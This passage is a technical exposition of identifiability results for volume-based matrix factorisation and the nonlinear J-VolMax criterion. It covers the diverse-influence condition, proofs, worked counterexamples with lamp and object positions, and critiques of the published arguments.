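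1. The vector Tu is the sum of the columns of T, each with a sign from u. Average its squared length over all 2^d sign vectors. The dot product of two different columns enters with a plus sign half the time and a minus sign the other half, so it cancels. Only the sum of the squared column lengths remains, and this sum is at most d.
2. There are d columns, so their squared lengths average at most 1. A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so the product of the squared lengths is also at most 1.
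3. |det T| is the volume of the box that the columns span. For given edge lengths a box is largest when the edges are perpendicular, so |det T| is at most the product of the column lengths, and hence at most 1.
4. Equality requires every column to have length 1 and all of them to be perpendicular. This is the definition of an orthogonal matrix.

Nguyen and Fu use the same lemma in their nonlinear proof, stated for the transpose of T.

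The lemma allows T to be orthogonal, and the contact condition rules out most orthogonal matrices. An orthogonal T preserves length, so for any sign vector u, Tu has length √d and lies on the surface of the outer ball. Translated to the polar set, the contact condition means that the polar set reaches this surface only at the sign vectors. So T maps every sign vector to a sign vector. If two sign vectors differ only in entry j, their difference is twice the j-th axis vector, up to sign. T maps this difference to a difference of two sign vectors, whose entries are 0, 2 or −2, so column j of T contains only 0, 1 and −1. Since the column has length 1, it has a single nonzero entry, and since the columns are perpendicular, their nonzero entries are in different rows. T is therefore a signed permutation, which can only reorder the components and flip their signs.

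### An example with eight features

Suppose there are two components, the positions of the lamp and the object, and eight features with rows (±a, ±(1−a)) and (±(1−a), ±a), where a lies between ½ and 1. Every row has L1 norm 1. When a is strictly between ½ and 1, no row contains a zero, and four features respond more strongly to the lamp while the other four respond more strongly to the object.

Rotating the two latent axes by 45 degrees makes the new components the sum and difference of the positions, up to scale. The L1 norm of every row becomes √2·a. Dividing the rows by this number brings their norms back to the bound of 1. Together, the rotation and division multiply the volume by 1/(2a²). The new rows have the same form as the old ones, with 1/(2a) in place of a.

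| a on the true axes | volume on the true axes | volume on the rotated axes | ratio | a on the rotated axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.72 | 2.13 | 0.78 | 0.625 |
| 0.707 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 0.6 | 2.08 | 2.89 | 1.39 | 0.833 |

At a = 0.8 the true axes give the larger volume, and at a = 0.6 the rotated ones do. The switch comes from the shape of the convex hull of the rows, which is an octagon. Four of its sides lie along the sides of the diamond, 1/√2 (about 0.707) from the centre, and the other four are a distance a from the centre. The octagon therefore contains the disc of radius 1/√2 only if a is at least 1/√2. When a is exactly 1/√2, the octagon still contains the disc but touches it at four extra points, so the contact condition fails. The octagon is then regular, and a turn of 45 degrees leaves it unchanged.

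At a = 0.6 the true axes fail the condition, but the rotated axes satisfy it because their value of a is 0.833. A feature that responds to the lamp at a rate of 0.6 and to the object at 0.4 responds mostly to the sum of the two positions and only slightly to their difference. The theorem therefore guarantees that volume maximisation will find the sum and difference as the components, even if a person would name the lamp and the object as the causes.

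If the rows of a learned W are sufficiently scattered, no substantially different factorisation has an equal or larger volume, and repeated runs that reach the optimum will agree. But a researcher with the data for a = 0.6 would obtain a W that meets this condition and still mixes the lamp with the object. To conclude that the learned components are the true ones, the researcher has to assume that the condition holds for the true W.

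Two assumptions from work on nonlinear mixtures would not distinguish between the two pairs of axes in this example. The columns of W are perpendicular and equally long, and they stay so after any rotation, so both versions of W satisfy a requirement that the columns be orthogonal. Neither version has any zeros, so counting zeros does not help either.

### How much spread the condition requires

Before Tatli and Erdogan, the theorems for the L1 ball assumed that the bounded vectors include all of its corners. For the rows of W, this means that every component has one feature that responds positively to it and to no other component, and another that responds negatively to it and to no other component. The eight-feature example meets this assumption at a = 1. The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker. It holds at a = 0.8, for example, where every component affects every feature.

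Dense influence requires many rows, however. The inscribed ball touches each side of the L1 ball at that side's centre, so the hull can contain the inscribed ball only if the rows on each side surround its centre, which takes at least d rows per side. There are 2^d sides, and a row without zeros lies on only one, the side that matches its pattern of signs. A fully dense W therefore needs at least d·2^d rows, which is 8 for two components and 10,240 for ten. Zeros reduce the number, since a row with zeros lies on several sides at once. If every row has k nonzero entries, the minimum is d·2^k, or 80 for ten components with k = 3.

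A 3DIdent image has 150,528 features, which would provide enough rows even for ten dense components, but twenty components would need about 21 million rows. The rows that count must also reach the L1 bound exactly, and a finite number of rows drawn at random from inside the ball will almost never do so. Real data will therefore probably meet the condition only approximately, and the exact theorem gives no error bound for that case.

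Sparse factors need far fewer vectors. Hu and Huang's *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization* (2023) analyses a related criterion, which minimises the volume of W while bounding the L1 norm of each row of H. Each bound therefore applies to one component's values across all observations. This doesn't restrict the model, because the scale of a component is arbitrary. A bound on the rows of W, which compares the influences of different components on one feature, would restrict it.

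Hu and Huang also bounded how often random data fail to meet their version of the scattering condition. In their model, each entry of H is nonzero with probability p, and the nonzero values follow a normal distribution. With d components and n observations, the chance that recovery is not guaranteed is at most 4·exp(d log d − n·p(1−p)). For ten components and p = 0.3, 150 observations bring this below 0.1%. Hu and Huang show that checking the condition for a particular matrix amounts to solving a nonconvex optimisation problem that is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known that works in every case.

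Their theorem needs W to have at least as many rows as columns, which excludes the large dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Sun and Huang (2025) remove this limit in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*. They minimise a weighted sum of the L1 norms of the rows of H plus the log volume of the dictionary, and prove that this recovers the dictionary if H satisfies a strong form of the scattering condition. The result does not carry over directly to ordinary sparse autoencoders, because their training objective has no volume term.

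### A condition that is also necessary

Tatli and Erdogan's theorem gives a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for volume maximisation to succeed. For example, six features with the rows (±⅔, ±⅓) and (0, ±1) have a hull that extends only ⅔ of the way along the first axis, so it does not contain the disc of radius 0.707 that the theorem requires. Volume maximisation still recovers the true axes. In two dimensions, T is determined by the images of the sign vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and |det T| is half the area of the parallelogram spanned by these images. Both images must lie in the polar set of the rows, a hexagon with corners at (±1, ±1) and (±1.5, 0). Two neighbouring sign vectors span an area of 2, while a sign vector and the corner at (1.5, 0) span only 1.5. No pair of points in the hexagon spans an area greater than 2, so the largest |det T| is 1, and only signed permutations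 reach it.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a different criterion. Its model is an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are linear maps plus constants, and whose internal units, called neurons, cannot have negative activity. Among all such autoencoders that reconstruct the data exactly, the criterion selects the one with the smallest sum of squared activity and squared weights, where λ sets how much the weights count relative to the activity. The criterion models energy use in the brain and does not involve volume.

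They call their condition tight scattering. It requires the convex hull of the component values, after subtracting their means, to contain a certain ellipsoid and to touch it only along the axes. The condition holds if and only if each neuron in the optimal autoencoder depends on at most one component and every component has at least one neuron. The ellipsoid depends on the covariance and the minimum values of the components, on λ, and on the dot products between the columns of the mixing matrix, whereas in the theorem of Tatli and Erdogan it depends only on the polytope.

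Whether a neuron represents a single component can depend on the mixing matrix, even when the components and the training objective stay the same. In one simulated data set, the autoencoder separated the components when the matrix's columns were perpendicular and mixed them when the columns pointed in partly opposite directions. In another, it separated the components when the columns were partly aligned and mixed them when the columns were perpendicular.

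Dorrell and colleagues also ask when the activity of single neurons is unique, whether or not it matches any true component. Rotating the whole population's activity preserves all the dot products between its responses but usually scrambles what each neuron responds to. However, if the responses of different neurons are sufficiently scattered, every rotation other than a reordering makes some activity negative. They applied this test to grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves and come in groups with different spacings. Cells from two groups passed unless the spatial frequency of one group was close to a whole multiple of the other's.

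### Nonnegative data, noise and the choice of criterion

Qi and colleagues prove their theorem much as Tatli and Erdogan do, but with the set of nonnegative vectors in place of the L1 ball. Without negative entries, the scattering condition requires each column of W to contain at least d − 1 zeros, so every component must leave some features unaffected, which rules out dense mixtures. Minimum-volume factorisation requires the same number of zeros in each row of H, so it suits data in which each component is sometimes absent. When all the components are always present, the method of Qi and colleagues is more suitable.

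They compared the two methods on artificial sediment samples, each a mixture of four known grain-size distributions. Every sample contained all four, in proportions between 0.0003 and 0.8006. The maximum-volume method came closer to the true distributions. One minimum-volume estimate blended about 92% of one true distribution with 5% of another and 3% of a third. The error was larger in a second data set with three distributions, where the smallest proportion was 0.0506. These tests favour the maximum-volume method by design, since the samples break the minimum-volume assumption.

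On 2,429 photographs of faces, maximising the volume of W gave sparser basis images, many of which resembled eyes, noses and other parts. The true components of the photographs are unknown, and the method tends to produce sparse columns whether or not the true ones are sparse, so recognisable parts are weak evidence that it recovered the true components.

Qi and colleagues also analysed how 30 population groups, defined by sex, age and survey year, divided their time among 18 activities. With three components, both methods produced one associated mainly with education. For males aged 12 to 24 in 1975, the weight of this component was 84% with the method that minimises the volume of W and 55% with the method that maximises it. Readers need to decide which scattering assumption suits the data before treating these weights as facts about young men.

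When the data are noisy, a method has to balance volume against the quality of the fit. Vu Thanh and Gillis show that minimising the volume of W and maximising the volume of H then no longer give the same answer, so one has to choose between them. In a hyperspectral image of water, soil and trees, minimising the volume of W set the spectrum of water to zero in 24 bands, although water reflects some light at every wavelength. Water is dark, so shrinking its spectrum reduces the volume while barely worsening the fit. In another image, a heavy weight on the volume term reduced one column of W to zero.

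Maximising the volume of H avoids this loss of a component, but as the weight on the volume grows, the method becomes biased towards assigning each pixel to a single material and making the materials cover equal numbers of pixels. Vu Thanh and Gillis propose a normalised version that allows these numbers to differ. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) studies the effect of noise on the minimum-volume method under a stronger version of the scattering requirement.

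The algorithm of Qi and colleagues also relies on the exact equivalence. Maximising the volume of W directly is awkward, so they minimise the volume of H instead, even when the data are noisy. Their theorem covers the noiseless problem, and with noise the two problems can have different optima.

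## The nonlinear criterion: largest Jacobian volume under a bound on influence

A linear mixture has a single matrix of influences, W. A nonlinear mixture has a different one at every point, the Jacobian of f, so a volume rule has to combine many matrices. Nguyen and Fu do this by averaging the log volume over the data. They choose an encoder ĝ and a decoder f̂ that

maximise E[log det(JᵀJ)]

subject to ‖Jᵢ‖₁ ≤ C for every observed feature i, and x = f̂(ĝ(x)) for every x on the data surface.

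Here J is the Jacobian of the decoder at the code ŝ = ĝ(x), and Jᵢ is its i-th row. The criterion is called J-VolMax. Since det(JᵀJ) is the square of the Jacobian volume, the objective is twice the expected log volume, and the factor of two doesn't affect which pair is best. Because of the logarithm, the objective is minus infinity if J loses rank on any set of data with positive probability.

The bound prevents a trivial way of increasing the volume. Suppose the encoder divides every code number by 10 and the decoder first multiplies each by 10. Reconstruction is unchanged, but every derivative of the decoder is ten times larger, so the volume grows by a factor of 10^d. Without a bound, repeating this would increase the volume indefinitely. The value of C is unimportant, because doubling C only halves the scale of the code.

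Without the reconstruction constraint, the code would not have to describe the data. The sum of the squared entries of J is at most mC², so the volume is at most (mC²/d)^(d/2). If m is a multiple of d, a linear decoder reaches this limit by assigning m/d features to each code coordinate, regardless of the data.

### Volume per unit of code

The Jacobian volume is the size of a small patch of the surface that the decoder's outputs cover, divided by the size of the matching patch of codes. Exact reconstruction requires the outputs to equal the data, so the surface has a fixed size. Maximising the volume therefore packs the same data into less code space rather than spreading out the outputs.

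With one component, the surface is a curve, and the bound prevents any feature from changing by more than C per unit of code. The best code moves along the curve as fast as the bound allows, so the most responsive feature always changes at a rate of exactly C. A stretch of curve where some feature changes quickly therefore takes up a longer interval of code than an equally long stretch where every feature changes slowly.

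For any number of components, a change of variables makes this precise. Let p(x) be the density of the data per unit of surface and q(ŝ) the density of the code. A patch of surface and its matching patch of codes contain the same probability, so

q(ŝ) = p(x) · √det(JᵀJ).

Taking logarithms and averaging gives

½ E[log det(JᵀJ)] = H(x) − H(ŝ),

where H is the differential entropy, the average of minus the log density, which is low when a distribution is concentrated. H(x) depends only on the data. As long as both entropies are finite, J-VolMax therefore selects the code with the lowest entropy among all exact codes that respect the bound.

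In the linear example with eight features and a = 0.8, a code made of the sum and difference of the two positions must stretch by a factor of 1.13 along both axes to bring the rows of its decoder within the bound. It then fills 1.28 times the area of the true code, and its entropy is higher by log 1.28, or about 0.25.

The entropy formula also explains why measure-preserving maps don't change the objective, since they don't change the distribution of the code. It also shows that J-VolMax doesn't reward independent coordinates. The joint entropy of a code is the sum of its coordinates' entropies minus a measure of their dependence, so dependence lowers the joint entropy when the coordinate entropies are fixed.

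### InfoMax and maximum likelihood

InfoMax, an approach to independent component analysis that Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 1995, also optimises a Jacobian term. It squashes each code coordinate into the interval from 0 to 1 and maximises the entropy of the result, which spreads the squashed code as evenly as possible over a box. Its objective uses the Jacobian of the encoder followed by the squashing function. A large encoder volume means a small decoder volume, so InfoMax pushes in the opposite direction from J-VolMax, which packs the code as tightly as the bound on influence allows.

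Maximum likelihood starts from an assumed density p₀ for the components. By the same change of variables, the log density that the model gives to an observation is

log p₀(ŝ) − ½ log det(JᵀJ),

so a large decoder volume counts against the model. On average, this expression equals −H(x) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the code's distribution to p₀, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Maximum likelihood therefore favours any code with the assumed distribution, including every measure-preserving scramble of the true components that the model can represent. J-VolMax assumes no distribution and depends on the row bound to exclude the scrambles.

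Nguyen and Fu say that neither framework had yet produced an identifiability result for nonlinear mixtures. Manring and Huang's 2026 theorem on kinked densities is one for maximum likelihood.

### The diverse-influence condition

Nguyen and Fu posted their paper on 19 October 2025 and revised it two days later. Their NeurIPS poster has the same condition, criterion and theorem as the revision. In the abstract for the conference proceedings, they call the conditions "suitable" instead of "reasonable", which makes no mathematical difference.

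The condition applies the scattering requirement from the linear theorem to the rows of the true Jacobian. At each point s there must be positive weights w₁(s), …, w_d(s) such that every row y satisfies Σₖ |yₖ|/wₖ ≤ 1. These weights define a stretched L1 ball B with corners at ±wₖ on each axis. Its largest inscribed ellipsoid, E, extends a distance wₖ/√d along axis k. The condition then has two parts:

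1. The convex hull of the rows contains E and lies inside B.
2. The polar set of the hull touches the boundary of the polar set of E only at the 2^d points (±1/w₁, …, ±1/w_d).

The weights and the arrangement of the rows may change from point to point, as long as both parts hold at every point.

The condition guarantees somewhat less than Nguyen and Fu's explanation of it, which is that each component dominates at least two features, one that it raises and one that it lowers. If all the weights are 1, the absolute values of the entries in a row add up to at most 1. The condition then implies that, for each component, some row has an entry above 1/√d and another has an entry below −1/√d. With two components, such an entry has an absolute value above 0.71, which leaves less than 0.29 for the other component, so one component dominates. With five components, none has to dominate. Suppose there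 are 40 features, each responding to exactly two components at rates of ½ or −½, and every combination of two components and their signs occurs once. The condition holds, but every feature responds equally strongly to two components.

The condition requires the rows of the Jacobian to be scattered, although Manring and Huang summarise it as a requirement on the columns. The Jacobian has one row per observed feature, which is why the number of features matters so much.

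The minimum of 2d features follows from the flat sides of B. The ellipsoid touches each side at its centre, so each side must contain at least d rows, as in the linear case. Opposite sides share no points, so together they need at least 2d rows. If there are exactly 2d rows, every row must lie on one side of each opposite pair, and only the corners of B do. Each feature then responds to a single component, so any real mixing requires more than 2d features.

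Extra features whose rows lie inside B cannot break the condition, because they can only enlarge the hull. One example is a background pixel that never changes, whose row is all zeros. Nguyen and Fu argue that if the rows were random draws from a distribution that covers B, their hull would fill B as m grows. But this happens only in the limit, so for a finite number of features the argument supports only approximate scattering.

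The conclusion does not require each component to raise some features and lower others. A row and its negative have the same L1 norm, so they restrict the decoder in the same way. We can therefore add the negative of every row before checking the condition, and the argument from the linear case still works. This lowers the minimum number of features from 2d to d. It also allows components that act in only one direction, such as a lamp's brightness, which may brighten many pixels and darken none. The relative directions of the components' effects must still vary. If every pixel responds to both the lamp's brightness and an object's position, some pixels must respond to the two in the same direction and others in opposite directions.

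The condition doesn't involve the distribution of the components, so they may depend on each other. They must still vary separately to some extent, because if the lamp's position were an exact function of the object's, there would be only one component to recover. The Jacobian may also be completely dense, as in the eight-feature example with a = 0.8.

### Comparison with sparse and orthogonal Jacobians

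Sparse methods often minimise the L1 norm of the Jacobian to push entries to zero. J-VolMax uses the norm only to bound the rows, and maximises the volume within those bounds. Diverse influence amounts to an extreme form of sparsity when there are exactly 2d features, but with more features it covers some sparse Jacobians and infinitely many dense ones.

Sparsity has the advantage of not depending on the units of the observed features. A derivative of zero is still zero if one measures a pixel's brightness on a different scale. J-VolMax, however, applies the same bound C to every feature, so the choice of units can determine which components it recovers.

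For example, suppose a linear mixture of the lamp and object positions has eight features. Four respond to only one position, with rows (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), and four respond to both, with rows (±½, ±½). We then multiply the readings of the last four by three.

| Units of the last four features | Volume with lamp and object as the code | Volume with sum and difference as the code |
|---|---|---|
| original | 3.00 | 1.50 |
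| readings multiplied by three | 1.22 | 2.44 |

Both codes have been scaled so that their longest rows just meet a bound of 1. In the original units, the best code separates the lamp from the object. After the change of units, the best code gives their sum and difference, although the data contain the same information. The weights in the condition do not prevent this, since they rescale the components and not the features. Researchers often standardise gene readings or take their logarithms before analysis, and either step could change the components that J-VolMax finds.

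Orthogonality of the columns neither implies diverse influence nor follows from it. The eight-feature example with a = 0.6 has orthogonal columns but fails the diversity condition. The five rows (±1, 0), (0, ±1) and (½, ½) meet the condition, but the dot product of their columns is ¼. A single extra feature can break exact orthogonality, which is one reason orthogonality is hard to justify for real data.

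*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that orthogonal Jacobian columns and independent components are enough for identifiability. Any theorem of this kind has to exclude rotations of Gaussian data, which satisfy both assumptions. J-VolMax does not need the components to be independent.

### What the theorem concludes

Suppose that x = f(s), that the diverse-influence condition holds at every s, and that the encoder and decoder can represent any function. The theorem of Nguyen and Fu states that every optimal solution of J-VolMax satisfies

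ŝᵢ = ρᵢ(s_π(i)) for i = 1, …, d,

so J-VolMax achieves component-wise identifiability, with π a reordering and each ρᵢ invertible.

The bound sets the slopes of the functions ρᵢ. At the optimum, the code for component k changes at a rate of wₖ/C per unit of that component, up to sign. For the lamp, the code changes faster where the features respond more strongly to its position. Equal steps in the code therefore need not correspond to equal steps of the lamp, and averages or distances computed from the code may not match those computed from the true positions.

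Under the condition as worded, each weight may depend on all the components, but in this formula ρₖ can adjust the scale of component k only according to that component's own value. The published proof therefore works only if wₖ depends on sₖ alone. Many scenes violate this. For example, a small step sideways shifts a teapot's image further when the teapot is close to the camera, so the weight for its sideways position also depends on its distance. The proof doesn't cover such a scene, even if the rows are perfectly scattered at every point.

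A second theorem by Nguyen and Fu requires the condition only at N points that lie densely enough among the possible values of s. With probability close to 1, the average recovery error then shrinks roughly as 1/√N. But this theorem assumes that the log volumes for any two parameter settings differ by at least a fixed positive multiple of the distance between the settings. Ordinary neural networks cannot meet this assumption, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters without changing the decoder or its volume.

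### Where the condition is plausible, and why the data cannot confirm it

Pictures have some of the required diversity. As the white square slides across its black frame, pixels at the front edge brighten and pixels at the back edge darken, while changing its size affects the edges in a different pattern. But the condition has to hold at every point. If one object can hide completely behind another, then in some scenes no pixel changes when the hidden object moves slightly. One column of the Jacobian is then zero, so the condition fails for any choice of weights.

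Nguyen and Fu's most developed application is gene regulation. Transcription factors are proteins that activate some genes and repress others. Some factors affect a great many genes, which makes a strictly sparse Jacobian doubtful, and Nguyen and Fu consider it reasonable to assume that diverse influence holds approximately. This biological argument supports varied influences in general, but it provides little evidence about whether the rows surround the centre of every side of the ball, as the theorem assumes, or whether each weight depends on a single factor.

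Two later papers from the same group do not require diverse influence. Timilsina and colleagues rely on orthogonality instead, and *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* relies on sparsity, on the grounds that many transformations of images are local.

A researcher cannot check the condition directly, because it concerns the Jacobian of the unknown function f, but can check whether the rows of the trained decoder's Jacobian are scattered. If the theorem's assumptions hold and training has reached the optimum, the decoder's Jacobian is the true one with its columns reordered and rescaled, so its rows must be scattered too. If they are not, an assumption is false or training fell short of the optimum. Passing this check does not show that the components are correct, as the linear example with a = 0.6 illustrates.

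Evidence about the true Jacobian has to come from interventions or from knowledge of how the data arose. For example, a biologist could slightly raise the level of one transcription factor, hold the others steady and record how every gene responds. This would estimate one column of the Jacobian at one point. Repeating the experiment for each factor would estimate the whole matrix at that point, but the biologist would first need to know which factors to vary.

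## The nonlinear proof and the work done by full rank and continuity

Nguyen and Fu study the map h = ĝ∘f, which takes the true components of a scene to the scene's code. Recovery is component-wise if each coordinate of h depends on a single component. The matrix lemma from the linear case shows that, at any one point, each coordinate of h has a nonzero slope with respect to only one component. The nonlinear proof must also show that this component is the same at every point, and for this it needs full rank, continuity and a connected domain.

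### Why the Jacobian of h is invertible

Exact reconstruction means that f(s) = f̂(h(s)) for every scene. Differentiating both sides gives

J_f(s) = J_f̂(ŝ) · J_h(s).

J_h is a d-by-d matrix. If it lost rank, some small change in the components would leave the code unchanged to first order, and by this formula the observation as well. That cannot happen where J_f has full rank, so J_h is invertible there.

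A one-to-one f may lack full rank, as the earlier example x = s³ shows. A code equal to x still recovers the component, but J_h has no inverse at s = 0, and the rest of the proof relies on that inverse. The diverse-influence condition guarantees full rank because the rows of J_f must span all d directions if their convex hull contains an ellipsoid. The example fails this condition because the only row of J_f is zero at s = 0.

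Nguyen and Fu reach the same conclusion, but their proof makes two small mistakes. They infer that J_f has full rank because f is one-to-one. They also set J_f̂·J_ĝ equal to the identity, although this m-by-m matrix has rank at most d and so cannot be the identity when m exceeds d. The theorem still holds, because the chain rule above is enough to prove the conclusion.

### A ceiling on the volume at each scene

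Divide entry k of every row of J_f by the weight w_k from the diverse-influence condition. The rescaled rows lie in the ordinary L1 ball and are sufficiently scattered there. Multiplying them by the matrix

T = W · J_h⁻¹ / C,

where W is the diagonal matrix of weights, gives the rows of the learned decoder's Jacobian divided by C. The bound on influence keeps these inside the L1 ball as well. The lemma then says that |det T| ≤ 1, with equality only if T is a signed permutation. In terms of volumes,

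volume of f̂ at ŝ ≤ (volume of f at s) · C^d / (w₁ ⋯ w_d).

If the two sides are equal, J_h is a scaled permutation. It has one nonzero entry in each row and column, and the entry for component k is w_k/C up to sign. (Nguyen and Fu write C where the determinant bound should have C^d, which does not affect the argument.)

The right-hand side does not depend on the autoencoder. If some permitted autoencoder reaches this bound at every scene, then every optimal one must reach it at almost every scene, since falling short on a set of scenes with positive probability would lower the average. Nguyen and Fu build such an autoencoder by rescaling each true component separately. Their construction has a flaw, but the remaining steps are easier to follow if we first assume it works.

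### Continuity, and a map that folds the plane

An average ignores sets of probability zero, so the argument so far describes the slopes of h only at almost every scene. The map (max(s₁, s₂), min(s₁, s₂)) shows why this is not enough. It keeps the two positions in order where the lamp's is larger and swaps them where the object's is larger, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix everywhere except on the line s₁ = s₂, which has probability zero. But neither coordinate follows the lamp across all scenes. The map folds the plane along that line, so the scenes (3, 1) and (1, 3) both get the code (3, 1), and no decoder could reconstruct both.

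The proof excludes such maps by requiring J_h to be continuous. Suppose J_h were not a scaled permutation at some scene. Since J_h is invertible, one of its columns would have at least two nonzero entries. These entries would stay nonzero at all nearby scenes by continuity, and those scenes together have positive probability, contradicting the previous step. The max–min map avoids this contradiction only because its Jacobian jumps from one permutation to the other.

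For some data, the maximum and minimum are the right components. If a picture shows two identical balls on a shelf, the positions (3, 1) and (1, 3) give the same picture. The mixing function is then one-to-one only if we define the components as the positions of the right-hand and left-hand balls. No code could track one particular ball as it passes the other.

### One permutation for a connected domain

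J_h is now a scaled permutation at every scene, but the permutation might still differ between scenes. If a sequence of scenes with the same pattern of nonzero entries in J_h approaches another scene, the zeros stay zero in the limit because J_h is continuous. The other entries stay nonzero because the limit is invertible, so the limiting scene has the same pattern. The scenes with each pattern therefore form a closed set, and these finitely many disjoint sets cover the domain. A connected domain cannot be divided into more than one such nonempty set, so the same permutation holds throughout. J_h could switch patterns only by passing through a singular matrix, which full rank rules out.

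If the data form two separate clusters, the encoder may order the latent components differently in each. Suppose one photographer works in a small room and another in a large hall, with no scenes in between. The encoder may return (lamp, object) for the room and (object, lamp) for the hall. Swapping the two code coordinates exchanges two columns of the decoder's Jacobian, which changes neither the volume nor the L1 norm of any row, so both codes score the same under the volume criterion. A researcher who named the first coordinate "lamp" after looking at pictures of the room would misread the code for every picture of the hall. Even if the order is the same, the sign and offset of each coordinate may differ between the clusters.

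A few intermediate scenes make the domain connected, but they may give little protection in practice. If a narrow corridor in latent space joins the two clusters, a smooth map can bend the corridor so that the second cluster is rotated by 90 degrees. In that cluster, the lamp and the object then change places, and one of them also changes sign. The map is invertible everywhere and mixes the components only in the bend. In the linear example with eight features and a = 0.8, no rotation lowers the log volume by more than about 0.31. If 1% of the scenes lie in the bend, the average log volume falls by only about 0.003. The theorem excludes this code because it is not exactly optimal, but a training run that stops slightly short of the optimum could still produce it.

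### From slopes to components

With the permutation fixed, each code coordinate has a nonzero slope with respect to only one component. Nguyen and Fu conclude that the coordinate is a function of that component alone. This conclusion follows if the possible scenes fill a box, but not for every connected domain.

Suppose the scenes form a U, with the object low along one arm and high along the other. The lamp's position varies along both arms, which meet only where it is close to zero. The lamp's code could follow one curve along the first arm and a different curve along the second. Small movements of the object would never change the code, yet the same lamp position would have two codes.

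The value of the slope closes this gap. If the weight w₁ depends only on s₁, the lamp's code changes at the rate w₁(s₁)/C on both arms, and the sign of that rate cannot change within a connected domain. The two curves start at the same point and have the same slope, so they coincide.

### When the comparison autoencoder does not exist

The flaw is that the proof needs the restriction on the weights noted earlier. To reach the ceiling, the comparison autoencoder needs a component-wise map whose k-th slope equals w_k(s)/C at every scene, and this map exists only if w_k depends on s_k alone. Nguyen and Fu did not add this requirement to their revised paper or their conference poster.

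Without the restriction, the theorem's conclusion can be false. Let the lamp's position s₁ be uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and let the object's position s₂ be independent of it and uniform between 0 and 1. There are six observed features:

s₂, s₁ + s₂²/8, s₁ − s₂²/8, and the negatives of these three.

The mixing function is smooth and easy to invert. The rows of its Jacobian are (0, 1), (1, s₂/4), (1, −s₂/4) and their negatives. The diverse-influence condition holds at every scene with the weights w₁ = 1/(1 − s₂/4) and w₂ = 1, but w₁ depends on s₂. All six rescaled rows have L1 norm 1, and their hull extends at least 0.75 along the first axis, more than the required 0.707.

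Now set C = 1 and consider the code

ŝ₁ = 1.05 · s₁ / (1 − s₂/4), ŝ₂ = s₂.

It allows exact reconstruction, and every row of its decoder's Jacobian has an L1 norm of at most 1. Its first coordinate depends on both components. When the lamp is at 0.06, this coordinate is 0.063 if the object is at 0 and 0.084 if the object is at 1.

| | Decoder volume as a share of the volume of f (geometric mean over scenes) |
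|---|---|
| ceiling from the lemma | 0.87 |
| the mixed code above | 0.83 |
| best component-wise code | 0.78 |

A component-wise code must use the same scale for the lamp at every object position. To satisfy the bound when s₂ is large, it must stretch the lamp's axis everywhere or stretch part of the object's axis. The mixed code stretches the lamp's axis further only where the bound requires it, so it packs the data more tightly. It does better than every component-wise code, so none of them can be optimal for these data.

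The mixing in this example is slight, since the first coordinate of the mixed code has a correlation of 0.997 with the lamp's position. But recovery should be exact according to the theorem, and the published argument includes no bound on the mixing in such cases.

### Two scattered decoders must agree

A different uniqueness result holds for any weights. Suppose two decoders produce the same data and both satisfy the diverse-influence condition at every scene. If we rescale the rows of both Jacobians by their own weights, the second set of rows equals the first multiplied by some matrix T, and the first equals the second multiplied by T⁻¹. Both sets are scattered and lie in the L1 ball, so the lemma applies in both directions and gives |det T| ≤ 1 and |det T⁻¹| ≤ 1. So |det T| = 1, and T is therefore a signed permutation. If the possible scenes fill a box, continuity and full rank complete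 the argument as before.

This proof, which uses no average or comparison autoencoder, shows that the diverse-influence condition determines the components even where maximising the volume fails to find them. In the six-feature example, the decoder of the mixed code must violate the condition at some scenes, and a researcher could discover this by examining the decoder's Jacobian.

The result also makes that check more informative. Suppose the true mixing function meets the condition. If a trained autoencoder reconstructs exactly and its decoder also meets the condition at every scene, then its code is correct up to component-wise changes, regardless of the training loss.

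### The condition at finitely many points

The second theorem of Nguyen and Fu needs the condition at only N points. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error bound is

E‖ŝ − Π̂ρ̂(s)‖ ≤ 2L·R_N + 4M·√(2 ln(4/δ)/N).

The left-hand side is the average distance between the code and a reordered, component-wise function of the true components. L combines the largest slopes of f, the encoder and ρ̂, and M is an upper limit on the error. R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the permitted encoders, which measures how well they can fit random noise at N points. If this complexity is suitably limited, both terms shrink as 1/√N. For M = 1 and 95% confidence, the second term is about 11.8/√N, so reaching 0.1 takes about 14,000 points.

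N is the number of points at which the condition holds, not the number of training pictures. The theorem still assumes that the autoencoder maximises the volume over unlimited data. The bound treats the N points as random draws from all scenes. If the condition failed at 1% of scenes, the chance that 1,000 random draws would all satisfy it would be about 0.004%. So either the condition holds almost everywhere, or the bound applies only to the scenes where it holds.

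The points must also lie close together, so that small neighbourhoods around them overlap and contain most of the probability. How much they must contain depends on a two-sided Lipschitz condition. Let V(s; Θ) be the log determinant of the decoder's JᵀJ at scene s, for the parameters Θ. For every scene and any two parameter settings, the theorem requires

G_min‖Θ₁ − Θ₂‖ ≤ |V(s; Θ₁) − V(s; Θ₂)| ≤ G_max‖Θ₁ − Θ₂‖,

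and the probability inside the neighbourhoods, divided by the probability outside, must exceed G_max/G_min.

Swapping two hidden units breaks this condition for ordinary networks, and no model with more than one adjustable parameter can satisfy it. The right-hand inequality makes V continuous in the parameters, and the left-hand one makes it one-to-one. If we move the parameters once around a small circle, V is a single number that changes continuously and returns to its starting value, so it must take the same value at two different points on the circle. For those two settings the middle term is zero but the left-hand term is positive, which violates the left-hand inequality.

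The proof needs much less, because it applies the inequalities to only one pair of solutions at a time, a wrong solution and a rival with a larger volume near the N points. The rival does better on average if its gain near the points outweighs its loss elsewhere, and one could assume this directly. For example, if the rival gains at least 0.05 per scene near the points and loses at most 0.5 per scene elsewhere, it is guaranteed to do better when the neighbourhoods contain more than 10/11 of the probability (about 91%). But the assumption would have to cover every wrong solution, and when a code is only slightly mixed, the gain may be close to zero.

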